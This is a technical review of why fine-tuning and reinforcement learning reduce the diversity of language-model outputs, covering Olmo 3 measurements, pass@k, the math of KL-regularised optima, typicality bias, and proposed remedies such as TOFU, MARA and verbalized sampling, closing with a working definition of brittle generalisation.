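To test whether writing out the reasoning makes answers more alike, Karouzos and colleagues gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, so they had to answer at once. On GSM8K, removing the reasoning lowered the final model's accuracy from 93% to 75% but barely changed its mean distance, which was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without. Diversity did not recover on the other maths tasks, on code or on contested questions either.

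Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity recovered in no case, but their own scores for summaries contradict this.

| Summaries of | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| News, several sentences | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| News, one sentence | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

Without reasoning, these summaries also got worse. The judge preferred the model's longer news summaries to a reference summary 50% of the time, down from 98% with reasoning, so some of the recovered variety may be poor summaries. For most tasks, though, the result supports the view that the narrowing is in the model's weights and does not depend on the reasoning it writes before an answer.

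### Is the lost diversity only removed error?

A model's answers become more similar when it stops making mistakes, and few users would object to losing diversity that way. Karouzos and colleagues attribute to Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) the view that fine-tuning reduces diversity only by removing bad answers. If so, the correct answers alone should be as varied after fine-tuning as before.

Karouzos and colleagues tested this on six tasks with automatic checks, scoring all answers and correct answers separately. The table gives the mean embedding distance for the base model and the final Instruct model. The last column is the drop in distance among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers.

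| Task | All answers | Correct answers | Share of the loss found among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
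| HumanEval (programs) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On five of the six tasks, most of the diversity loss comes from correct answers becoming less varied, while on HumanEval nearly all of it comes from removing errors. The study's summary attributes similar shares of the loss to less varied correct answers on most tasks (57–64% for maths, 83% for IFEval and under 10% for HumanEval), but it gives 38% for MBPP. That seems to be a mistake, since 38% is the share due to removing errors.

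The HumanEval result is the least secure. The base model's answers were correct on only 1.6% of attempts, so few problems had two correct answers to compare. Errors can also inflate diversity considerably on this task. After longer training on code, one of the RL-Zero models had a mean distance of 0.44 over all answers, slightly above the base model's, but only 0.07 over the correct ones.

A measure of program structure, which doesn't depend on the embedding model, gives further evidence of narrowing on MBPP. The average difference between pairs of correct programs fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for the final Instruct model and 0.59 for the final Think model. On HumanEval, it was 0.59 for both the base model and the final Instruct model.

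The base model solves fewer hard problems, so its correct answers come disproportionately from easy ones. The table therefore understates the narrowing if hard problems allow more varied solutions than easy ones, and overstates it if they allow less varied solutions.

For stories and contested questions, no automatic check can separate good answers from bad ones. Some of a base model's variety on these tasks is of little use, since Springer and colleagues note that many base-model outputs are poor or off topic. But a story isn't wrong just because people prefer another one, and an answer from a different moral standpoint may be as good as the usual one. The objection is therefore weakest for the tasks where people are most likely to want variety.

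### Pass@k and repeated attempts

Loss of diversity can also reduce the benefit of trying again. Where a program can check answers, a system may draw many and keep one that passes. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p at each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark score is the average over its problems. Suppose model A always solves 6 of 10 problems and never solves the other 4, while model B solves each problem with probability 0.3.

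| Attempts (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

Model A is twice as good with one attempt, but model B overtakes it with three. A real example of this reversal is Olmo 3 on HumanEval, where the final Think model beats the final Instruct model with one attempt (87.7% to 81.2%), but Instruct leads with 16 (98.2% to 95.7%).

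In practice, p is unknown, and researchers estimate pass@k from n answers of which c are correct. Putting c/n in place of p gives a result that is too low on average. The usual unbiased estimator considers every way of choosing k answers from the n:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of k-answer sets that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct answers out of 16 and k = 5, the estimate is 0.54, while the simpler formula gives 0.49.

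Pass@k depends on how often a model solves each problem, not on how varied its correct answers are. A model that always gives the same correct solution to each problem has a perfect pass@k, so the measure cannot detect a loss of diversity among correct answers.

#### Evidence for a fall

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small models Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B on maths problems for ten passes through the data. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then fell. Across 100 answers to each GSM8K problem, Gemma's final results and sequences of arithmetic steps became less varied and its solutions closer in meaning, until most of the probability was on a single line of reasoning.

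Dang and colleagues attribute the fall in pass@k to a wider spread of success rates across problems. SFT raised the average success rate but pushed the rates for individual problems towards 0 or 1, as with model A. For a given pass@1, a wider spread means a lower pass@k. Further reinforcement learning did not reliably reverse this, and pass@k for larger k could fall again.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with models trained with RLVR. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary, the base models did better when both had many attempts. This suggests that RLVR can make a model more reliable on problems it already solves sometimes, while removing rare successes on others.

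#### Evidence against a general fall

Some of Dang and colleagues' own results limit the claim. When they fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, on 114,000 varied problems in maths, science and coding and tested it on competition maths, pass@16 and pass@32 still rose, though more slowly than before.

The fall is also partly reversible. Averaging the weights of an early and a late version of the same model gave a higher pass@1 than the late version and a higher pass@k than the early one. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the averaged model did 5–7% better than the late one when the system drew many answers and selected one. Reinforcement learning that started from the averaged model also reached a higher pass@1 with less data.

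The Olmo 3 results are the broadest evidence against a general fall, at least for 16 attempts. The table gives pass@16 as a percentage.

| Task | Base | Think | Instruct | Six RL-Zero models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH algebra | 75.6 | 78.8 | 81.2 | 77.4–80.8 |
| MATH geometry | 50.3 | 59.7 | 63.3 | 51.6–57.8 |
| MBPP | 54.0 | 58.0 | 53.2 | 53.0–56.0 |
| IFEval | 74.1 | 91.7 | 89.3 | 71.5–75.0 |
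| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | 61.0 | 65.5 | 76.2 | 50.5–68.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 28.5 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 27.5–30.6 |

On GSM8K, all models scored between 94% and 97%. The final Think and Instruct models had lost about two-thirds of the base model's diversity overall, but they scored clearly below it only on TruthfulQA. On CRUXEval, RLVR alone lowered the scores of five of the six RL-Zero models. Most of these five also did worse than the base model with a single attempt, so they had not simply become more reliable by losing breadth.

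Yue and colleagues' result concerns much larger numbers of attempts, so these figures do not refute it. Base models can also lose points by not giving their answers in the required format, which would lower their pass@16 and make fine-tuning look better than it is.

Majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers, benefits from variety as well. On MATH algebra, the Think model without reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on maths both got about 49% right at the first attempt. Voting over 16 answers added 7 points for the Think model and 15 for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were about twice as varied. Voting helps most when a model's wrong answers differ from one another. On TruthfulQA it lowered every model's score, because the most common answer was often a misconception.

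### The effect of chat templates

A chat template is the fixed text that software places around each message to mark who is speaking. Models see this text throughout fine-tuning, so the template alone may trigger the narrow behaviour they learned during it. Karouzos and colleagues report that *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) concludes that chat templates cause diversity to collapse.

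janus came across a related effect in 2022. Text-davinci-002 gave much more even random numbers when the prompt imitated a session with Python, a programming language. It was then even less biased than the base model davinci. With the same code inside a chat, the improvement was much smaller. The weights were the same in both cases, so the format of the prompt must account for the difference. This is one old model and one kind of question, however, and *Mysteries of mode collapse* also describes collapse in prompts that look nothing like a chat.

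Comparing a base model without a template to a fine-tuned model with one measures the combined effect of the template and the new weights. Suppressing the reasoning in Olmo 3 does not separate these effects, because the template remains. Leaving out the template also does not turn a fine-tuned model back into a base model. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) found that Qwen3 8B still attempted step-by-step reasoning without an instruction template.

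### Changing the loss in SFT

Skobelev and colleagues showed that SFT on a large sample of varied human answers can bring a model's diversity close to the human level. Developers often have narrower data, and several 2026 papers propose changes to how the model learns from such data, meant to limit the loss of diversity.

Klypa and Cherednichenko suspect that fine-tuning reduces diversity because the model neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgets some of what it learned in pretraining. Their loss function, TOFU (Tempered Focal), combines a remedy for each problem.

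TOFU uses the method of an earlier loss, GEM, to reduce forgetting. Ordinary SFT keeps pushing the probability of each example token towards 1. GEM calculates the loss from a sharpened copy of the model's distribution, as if at a temperature below 1. At a temperature of 0.5, a split of 90% to 10% becomes about 99% to 1%. Because the example token's sharpened probability is already close to 1, training pushes it up less, and the model's actual distribution stays broader.

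Against neglect of rare patterns, TOFU gives more weight to tokens that the model predicts poorly. It multiplies each token's update by

g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p

where p is the model's current probability for the example token and γ sets the strength of the effect. With γ = 2, a token at 90% has a weight of 0.03 and one at 30% has a weight of about 1. Focal loss, an older method from computer vision, uses this weighting without the sharpening.

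Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Three of the six had only gone through pretraining, which makes the effect of SFT easier to isolate. The table shows results for one of those three, OLMo 2 13B. Lower Self-BLEU means more varied wording. A language model scored quality from 0 to 5.

| Training | Stories: Self-BLEU | Stories: quality | Short prompts: Self-BLEU | Short prompts: quality |
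|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.3 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary SFT | 24.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| Focal loss | 15.9 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.6 | 27.0 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 4.1 |

Ordinary SFT made wording less varied for every model on both tests, except Qwen3 8B on stories. TOFU restored all of the lost variety on stories and most of it on short prompts, but slightly lowered quality. The recall-oriented training loss of Verine and colleagues produced the most varied text by far, but the text was worse than the base model's. Self-BLEU compares only wording, but TOFU also produced more distinct answers than the other training losses on NoveltyBench, which groups answers by meaning.

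Wording became less varied in this study but more varied on most tasks in the Olmo 3 study. The two studies used different training data and different measures. Self-BLEU measures how much phrasing recurs across answers, while EAD also falls when a single answer repeats itself.

The maths results show a trade-off between breadth and reliability. Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned three maths models and tested each on three benchmarks. TOFU had the highest pass@k in all nine model-benchmark pairs, but its average success rate per attempt was below that of ordinary SFT in eight. For Qwen 2.5 Math 7B on GSM8K, pass@k rose from 81.7% to 88.0%, while the average success rate fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. No one has yet tested whether the extra breadth would survive later reinforcement learning.

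*SED-SFT* (2026) protects diversity only at tokens where the reasoning could branch. According to the paper, protecting it at other tokens is unnecessary and may reduce accuracy.

### Separating the choice of content from the writing

Springer and colleagues changed both pretraining and SFT after observing that the diversity gap between base and fine-tuned models can grow with model size. They compared pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and used a language model to label features of their stories such as genre, location and the main character's name. Story variety increased with size in the base models but mostly decreased in the instruction-tuned ones. Asking for several stories at once increased variety but did not close the gap. Since the instruction-tuned models were finished commercial releases, the comparison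 does not show how much of the gap comes from SFT.

Their remedy separates what to write about from how to write it. It has three steps:

1. During pretraining, each section of text follows a short list of tags that another language model has written, such as its topic, setting and characters. The model learns to predict tags as well as text.
2. During SFT, each example answer also has tags in front of it, but the loss ignores them. The model learns how to write an answer that fits the tags, and its choice of tags stays close to what it learned in pretraining.
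3. In use, the model first writes tags at random according to its probabilities and then an answer to match. The user sees only the answer.

The table gives the average entropy of the story labels, so higher scores mean more variety.

| | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary pretraining | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotation training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
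| Annotation training, no tags in use | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

Annotation training closed about 85% of the diversity gap between ordinary SFT and the base model at 2.5 billion parameters, and 73% and 56% at the smaller sizes. Most of the benefit disappeared when the tags weren't used, so the diversity depends on the model choosing its subject before it starts to write.

The method had little effect on ability. At the largest model size, it averaged 62.3% over nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.4% for ordinary SFT, and scored 36.4% on GSM8K, compared with 35.4%. Its stories were more varied than those from ordinary SFT at a similar level of judged quality. Some are odd, though, such as a fairy tale in Springer and colleagues' paper that opens with a soaring crime rate and a decline in medicine.

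The main obstacle is that the tags have to be in the pretraining data. When Springer and colleagues added them only at the SFT stage, the stories were little more varied than after ordinary SFT, so the method cannot fix a model already pretrained without them.

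## Why training objectives concentrate a model's outputs

A model may lose diversity because the target distribution in training is narrow, or because training produces a distribution narrower than the target. Both happen, and they need different remedies.

### The optimum of KL-regularised training

RLHF and many forms of RLVR maximise the average reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model before this stage of training. For a single prompt, write q₀(y) for the probability of answer y under the reference model, q(y) for its probability under the model in training and r(y) for its reward. With a penalty of strength β, the objective is

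J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / q₀(y)]

The second sum is the reverse KL divergence, in nats. To find the distribution that maximises J, define

q*(y) = q₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of q₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β ln [q*(y)/q₀(y)] + β ln Z. If we put that into the objective, q₀ cancels and leaves

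J(q) = β ln Z − β KL(q‖q*)

Z does not depend on q, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. The optimum is therefore q*, which is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled to sum to 1.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues compare the probabilities of two answers at this optimum. Z cancels, so

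q*(y₁) / q*(y₂) = [q₀(y₁) / q₀(y₂)] × exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β)

When β is small, tiny differences in reward have large effects. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.01 between two answers multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A learned reward model rarely gives two answers the same score, so the optimum puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring answers.

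When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and the ratio is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. This is the usual case in RLVR, where every correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong answer gets 0. In the following example, answers A and B are both correct, and the reference model gives A nine times the probability of B.

| | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.001 | β = 0.001, B's reward 0.01 higher |
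|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.0004 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.9996 |
| Wrong answers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |

(The zeros are rounded.) With equal rewards, lowering β removes the wrong answers but doesn't change the ratio of A to B. Whether this is mode collapse depends on the target. GX-Chen and colleagues want all high-reward answers to have high probability, and by that standard 9 to 1 is a failure. If the target is the reference model's distribution over correct answers, no variety has been lost. The equal-reward optimum therefore cannot explain why Olmo 3's correct answers became less varied than its base model's, and most of that loss came before RLVR anyway.

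If the answer that is less likely in the reference model has the higher reward, one value of β makes the two answers equally likely. That value is the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a model with 100 possible outputs and two good regions, with rewards of 0.75 and 1 and reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The two regions should be equally likely at β = 0.25 / 1.90, or about 0.13. In the simulation, the lower-reward region was more likely at β = 0.15, and the higher-reward region was more likely at β = 0.10.

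Some developers add an entropy bonus of strength η. The optimum then raises q₀ to the power β/(β + η), so when η = β, a 9 to 1 ratio under q₀ between two outputs with equal reward becomes 3 to 1. Probability ratios still depend exponentially on differences in reward, with β + η in place of β.

### Nonzero probability and adequate coverage

With a KL penalty, any answer that was possible under the reference model remains possible at the optimum, for any β above zero and any finite rewards. This is because the optimum weights each reference probability by an exponential, which is never zero. The penalty would therefore prevent mode collapse if the term meant that an answer's probability fell to exactly zero.

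The guarantee still allows severe collapse, because a nonzero probability can be tiny. In the last column of the table, A's probability has fallen from 54% to about 0.04%, so a user would see A about once in 2,450 answers. With the reference model as the target, this is (0.0005, 0.54)-collapse by Lin and colleagues' definition. The wrong answers also remain possible in theory, but their probability has more than 400 zeros after the decimal point.

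### Why forward KL need not help

Because reverse KL is "mode-seeking", an obvious remedy is to penalise forward KL, KL(q₀‖q), instead. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the optimum to

q(y) = β q₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Two answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so a ratio of 9 to 1 again stays at 9 to 1.

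Unequal rewards have a milder effect than before because the formula has no exponential. In the last column of the table, forward KL would leave A with 5.4% instead of 0.04%, but a reward gap of 0.01 still cuts A's share by a factor of ten.

The usual intuition about the two directions of KL comes from a different situation, in which a model is too simple to match a fixed target. For example, a bell curve fitted to two separate peaks covers one peak under reverse KL and spreads over both under forward KL. A model flexible enough to match the target reaches it under either direction. Minimising forward KL towards q* amounts to supervised fine-tuning on answers drawn from q*, which some methods approximate by fine-tuning a model on its own highest-scoring answers. Adding a forward KL penalty to a reward is a different objective.

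### Typicality bias

The reward may itself favour answers that were already likely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters prefer familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge easily processed statements to be truer. If raters carry this habit into their comparisons, a reward model will learn it:

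r(y) = true quality + α ln q₀(y)

Here the base model's log-probability stands in for familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α using HelpSteer, a public dataset of answers with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an error of about 0.07. Part of the effect may be a reasonable preference for clear writing, since equally correct answers can differ in quality and a clumsy or confusing answer is also improbable.

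Putting the biased reward into the formula for q* gives

q*(y) ∝ q₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

Among equally good answers, training now sharpens the reference distribution instead of preserving it. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, so a probability ratio of 9 to 1 between two answers becomes 81 to 1. This is the same as lowering the temperature to 0.5, except that it acts on whole answers rather than single tokens.

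The measured α of 0.57 cannot be inserted directly into the formula, because it was estimated from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the equivalent α is 0.0057. With β = 0.1, this gives an exponent of 1.06 and a ratio of about 10 to 1, whereas the unconverted α would give an exponent of 6.7 and a ratio of about 2.5 million to 1. The bias matters much more at a smaller β. With β = 0.001, the exponent for these 100-token answers is 6.7. The HelpSteer result therefore supports the direction of the effect but does not establish its size.

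Typicality bias also leaves some collapse unexplained. RLVR with an automatic check has no human raters, and SFT does not use comparisons.

#### Asking for several answers

*Verbalized Sampling* addresses mode collapse by changing the prompt. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of just one joke. The most likely list of five contains different jokes, even though the most likely single joke may always be the same.

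The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and drew 30 answers to each creative writing prompt. The table gives the mean embedding distance between answers as a percentage, averaged over models.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
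| The same, after step-by-step thinking | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Human raters agreed on the order, scoring pairs of jokes 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). In a separate comparison, the method recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The method's basic version lowered writing quality somewhat, mainly in smaller models.

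Asking for a list of five answers instead of a single answer accounts for 59% of the improvement on stories and 89% on jokes, and asking for probabilities accounts for the rest.

An independent test found even less benefit from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models simple questions with many valid answers and measured how many of those answers they covered. When the user's prompt asked for all the answers, Llama 8B covered 92.4% within its first 100 answers and GPT-4o covered 92.8%. Adding probabilities to the same request raised Llama 8B's coverage to 93.8% but lowered GPT-4o's to 87.2%. With the original Verbalized Sampling prompt, Llama 8B covered only 89.3% and GPT-4o only 77.6%.

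Asking for a list works well enough to show that fine-tuned models can still produce many answers they rarely give by default. This is weak evidence for typicality bias, because asking for a list would help regardless of what caused the collapse.

### Collapse during training

The formula for q* describes where training would end if it ran to completion. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, examine what happens on the way. They start with the simplest possible model, which has one score for each whole answer and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Training raises the average reward, also known as the expected return, in small steps and without a KL penalty. If a(y) is the answer's advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward, then

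rate of change of ln [q(y₁)/q(y₂)] = q(y₁) a(y₁) − q(y₂) a(y₂)

Training multiplies each answer's advantage by the answer's current probability, so a common correct answer gains faster than a rare one with the same reward. In the example from the earlier table, A goes from 9 times as likely as B to about 66 times as likely by the time training has cut the wrong answers from 40% to 1%.

Sinha and colleagues overstate the case when they call this collapse inevitable, even with equal rewards and any KL penalty. If every answer has the same reward, all advantages are zero, so nothing changes. If some answers are wrong, the advantages of the correct ones shrink as the wrong ones disappear, so the lead grows more and more slowly. A KL penalty changes the objective to one whose optimum restores the 9 to 1 ratio. When β is very small, though, the pull towards that ratio may be too weak to matter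 in a real training run.

Experiments show more collapse than the optimum implies. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, in most cases 1, which the base model preferred. The optimum would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so a run that settled on 2 cannot have reached it.

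Sinha and colleagues report a similar case on a small grid where two goals give the same reward, but 35 paths lead to the first and 7 to the second. Spreading probability evenly over the paths would reach the first goal five times as often as the second. Ordinary training with an entropy bonus found both goals early, but by the end nearly 100% of its paths led to the first.

### Rescaling the reward

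If the optimum is the problem, a developer can choose rewards that lead to a better one. GX-Chen and colleagues call their method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In each batch of answers, it works as follows:

1. Set a threshold for a good answer.
2. Among the good answers, pick the one with the highest probability under the reference model. This is the anchor, z.
3. Give every good answer y the reward r(z) + β ln [q₀(z)/q₀(y)], and leave the other rewards alone.

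In the formula for q*, the extra term cancels the difference in reference probability, so all good answers become equally likely. The change to the reward can be tiny. With β = 0.001, a bonus of 0.0022 offsets a 9 to 1 ratio in reference probability.

On the task with 1 and 2, many runs with MARA produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the format. MARA worked with either direction of KL penalty, which supports the view that the reward and the reference model matter more than the direction.

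The results on open-ended questions are less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on real user requests with a learned reward model. The number of distinct answers per prompt was 4.01 before training, 3.88 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 4.14 or 4.62 with MARA, depending on the direction of the penalty. With standard errors of about 0.25, only the 4.62 is noticeably different, and only slightly. A second reward model, not used in training, rated the answers from both MARA versions higher than those from ordinary training. But the semantic diversity score fell from 0.220 to about 0.19 after training, with or without MARA.

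One limitation of MARA's formula is that it equalises the probabilities of individual strings of text, so a joke that the model can word in eight ways would get eight times the probability of a joke with one wording.

Sinha and colleagues instead remove the probability from the update. They modify GRPO, a common algorithm that draws a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Before that comparison, they divide each reward by the share of the group's answers that reached the same outcome. In theory, training then makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward.

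They tested the modified version of GRPO on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with a known, finite set of valid solutions. On puzzles about cause and effect, ordinary GRPO found 16% of the solutions and the modified version found 44%. The share rose from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional shapes and from 10% to 61% for logical rules. The 44% came from the best of 15 combinations of settings, but even the worst found 18%, slightly more than ordinary GRPO.

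The method works only if a program can recognise when two outcomes are identical, so it suits puzzles and molecules better than stories. Estimates from small groups are rough, and a rare outcome in a large group can receive an extreme reward, so the method caps the correction. Making probability proportional to reward is also undesirable when rewards are graded, because a mediocre answer with half the reward of an excellent one would appear half as often. On the grid, the model still produced only a few paths to each goal.

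### Changing the divergence

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, blame reverse KL and propose a different penalty. Before training, the model attempts each problem eight times. Problems it nearly always solves form the mastered set, and the rest form the harder set. On the harder set, training maximises the reward with no penalty. On the mastered set, training only penalises divergence from the original model, using either forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. The penalty uses answers the original model wrote in advance, so the model in effect rehearses what it could already do.

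The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after training on database queries. Bird is a test of the same kind as the training data, and Spider covers other databases. The maths column averages pass@k over six benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64.

| Training | Bird, single answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
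| GRPO, reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Rehearsal, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Rehearsal, JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Rehearsal preserved the model's maths ability, which the other methods damaged. But on Bird, forward KL with rehearsal had no better pass@16 than ordinary reverse KL, and no method in the table matched the original model. Training without any penalty also lowered pass@16, so reverse KL cannot be the only cause. Forward KL with rehearsal changes both the divergence and which problems carry a penalty, so the benefit may come largely from the rehearsal. Pass@k also doesn't measure whether the correct answers stayed varied.

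Stronger protection lowers single-answer accuracy. When Li and colleagues used all the training problems for both purposes, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the original model, but single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4%, below ordinary GRPO. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) proposes a family of divergences between forward and reverse KL, so that developers can choose how much precision to give up for diversity.

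### Rewarding difference directly

A developer can also reward the model for varied outputs, but the outputs may then vary in the wrong way. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) examined two methods that add a diversity bonus to RLVR on maths problems. DQO rewards distance between embeddings, and DIVER rewards differences in wording or in the equations. After training, the models used fewer distinct approaches in every setting. DIVER maintained its own diversity scores, but 80.6% of the gain in varied wording came from pairs of solutions that took the same approach.

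*Forty Shades of Blue* uses the prompt to vary a model's answers. Its method, MoDA (Mode-Conditioned Diversity Alignment), trains one model under six instructions, "You are role 1" to "You are role 6", with no description of the roles. For each request, the model writes one answer in each role, and an answer that is good enough receives a bonus for its distance from the most similar of the other five. Measuring distance from the nearest answer prevents one unusual response from producing a bonus for the whole group. Over training, the roles specialise in different kinds of answer.

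MoDA raised Qwen3 8B's mean embedding distance on unseen Infinity-Chat prompts by 265%. The strongest competing method was DivPO, a version of DPO that favours answers that are both good and unusual. MoDA's embedding distance was 0.482 against DivPO's 0.274, and its effective number of answers was 4.4 against 2.86. Accuracy on seven general tests rose by 10.3 percentage points over the original model, so the extra variety did not reduce ability. Because training directly rewards distance between embeddings, the embedding scores probably overstate the method's benefit. The count of 40 different shades of blue is more convincing because it doesn't depend on embeddings.

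MoDA needs a reward model and, for each prompt, five answers from the original model to set the quality threshold. Its diversity also depends on the roles. Six roles that each gave their own fixed answer would look varied together, even though each had collapsed completely. Without a role in the prompt, the model returns to its standard behaviour. This is useful for factual questions, but someone who asks for a joke without specifying a role may still get the usual one.

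## What counts as brittle generalisation

The term "brittle generalisation" has no standard definition. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) uses "brittle" for language models that do badly on data distributed differently from their training data, which would include data that is simply harder. *Generalization or Memorization* (Zhang, 2025) uses it for verbatim memorisation. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses it for image classifiers that fail under shifts people do not find challenging. The definition below builds on this last usage because it is narrow enough to test.

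### A working definition

A trained model generalises in a brittle way if three conditions hold:

1. It does well on new inputs from a familiar source.
2. The inputs then change in a way that leaves the task and its difficulty essentially the same.
3. Its performance falls far more than any remaining difference in difficulty can explain.

Difficulty must be measured independently of the model being tested, for example by how well people or other models do on the same inputs. If it were defined by the model's own score, every drop in that score would mean the inputs had become harder, and no model could count as brittle.

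Accuracy can fall because a change makes the questions harder. Suppose a model gets each single-digit product right 99% of the time. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes 9 such products, and multiplying two six-digit numbers takes 36. Ignoring errors in the additions, the model's accuracy should fall from 91% to 70% even if it applies the same method equally well. Only a much larger fall, such as to 20%, would be a sign of brittleness.

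If a benchmark's questions were in the training data, a high score on them does not establish the first condition. The model may have memorised the answers, and a lower score on altered questions may only reflect that memorisation. Evaluators can distinguish brittleness from the ordinary gap between training and test scores by first testing the model on unaltered, unpublished questions from the same source.

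| | Training examples | New examples, same source | Changed examples, same difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting, including pure memorisation | High | Low | Low |
| Brittle generalisation | High | High | Low |
| Robust generalisation | High | High | High |
| Equally poor everywhere | Low | Low | Low |

Memorisation does not harm generalisation if the model has also learned the rule. A person can know 12 × 12 by heart and still be able to multiply other numbers.

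A model that is equally poor everywhere is not brittle, because it never performed well to begin with. For the same reason, a small drop in accuracy can be misleading. On a test with four options, where chance is 25%, a model that starts at 30% can lose only 5 points before it reaches chance.

A rewording that changes the meaning of a question is an unfair test if the marking still expects the old answer. Romanou and colleagues accept a rewording only if it keeps the expected answer. The working definition is broader because it requires the same task but allows the answer to change. For example, changing "safe" to "unsafe" in a question about medicines changes the right answer. A model that repeats its old answer has then failed, so consistent answers are not always a sign of robustness.

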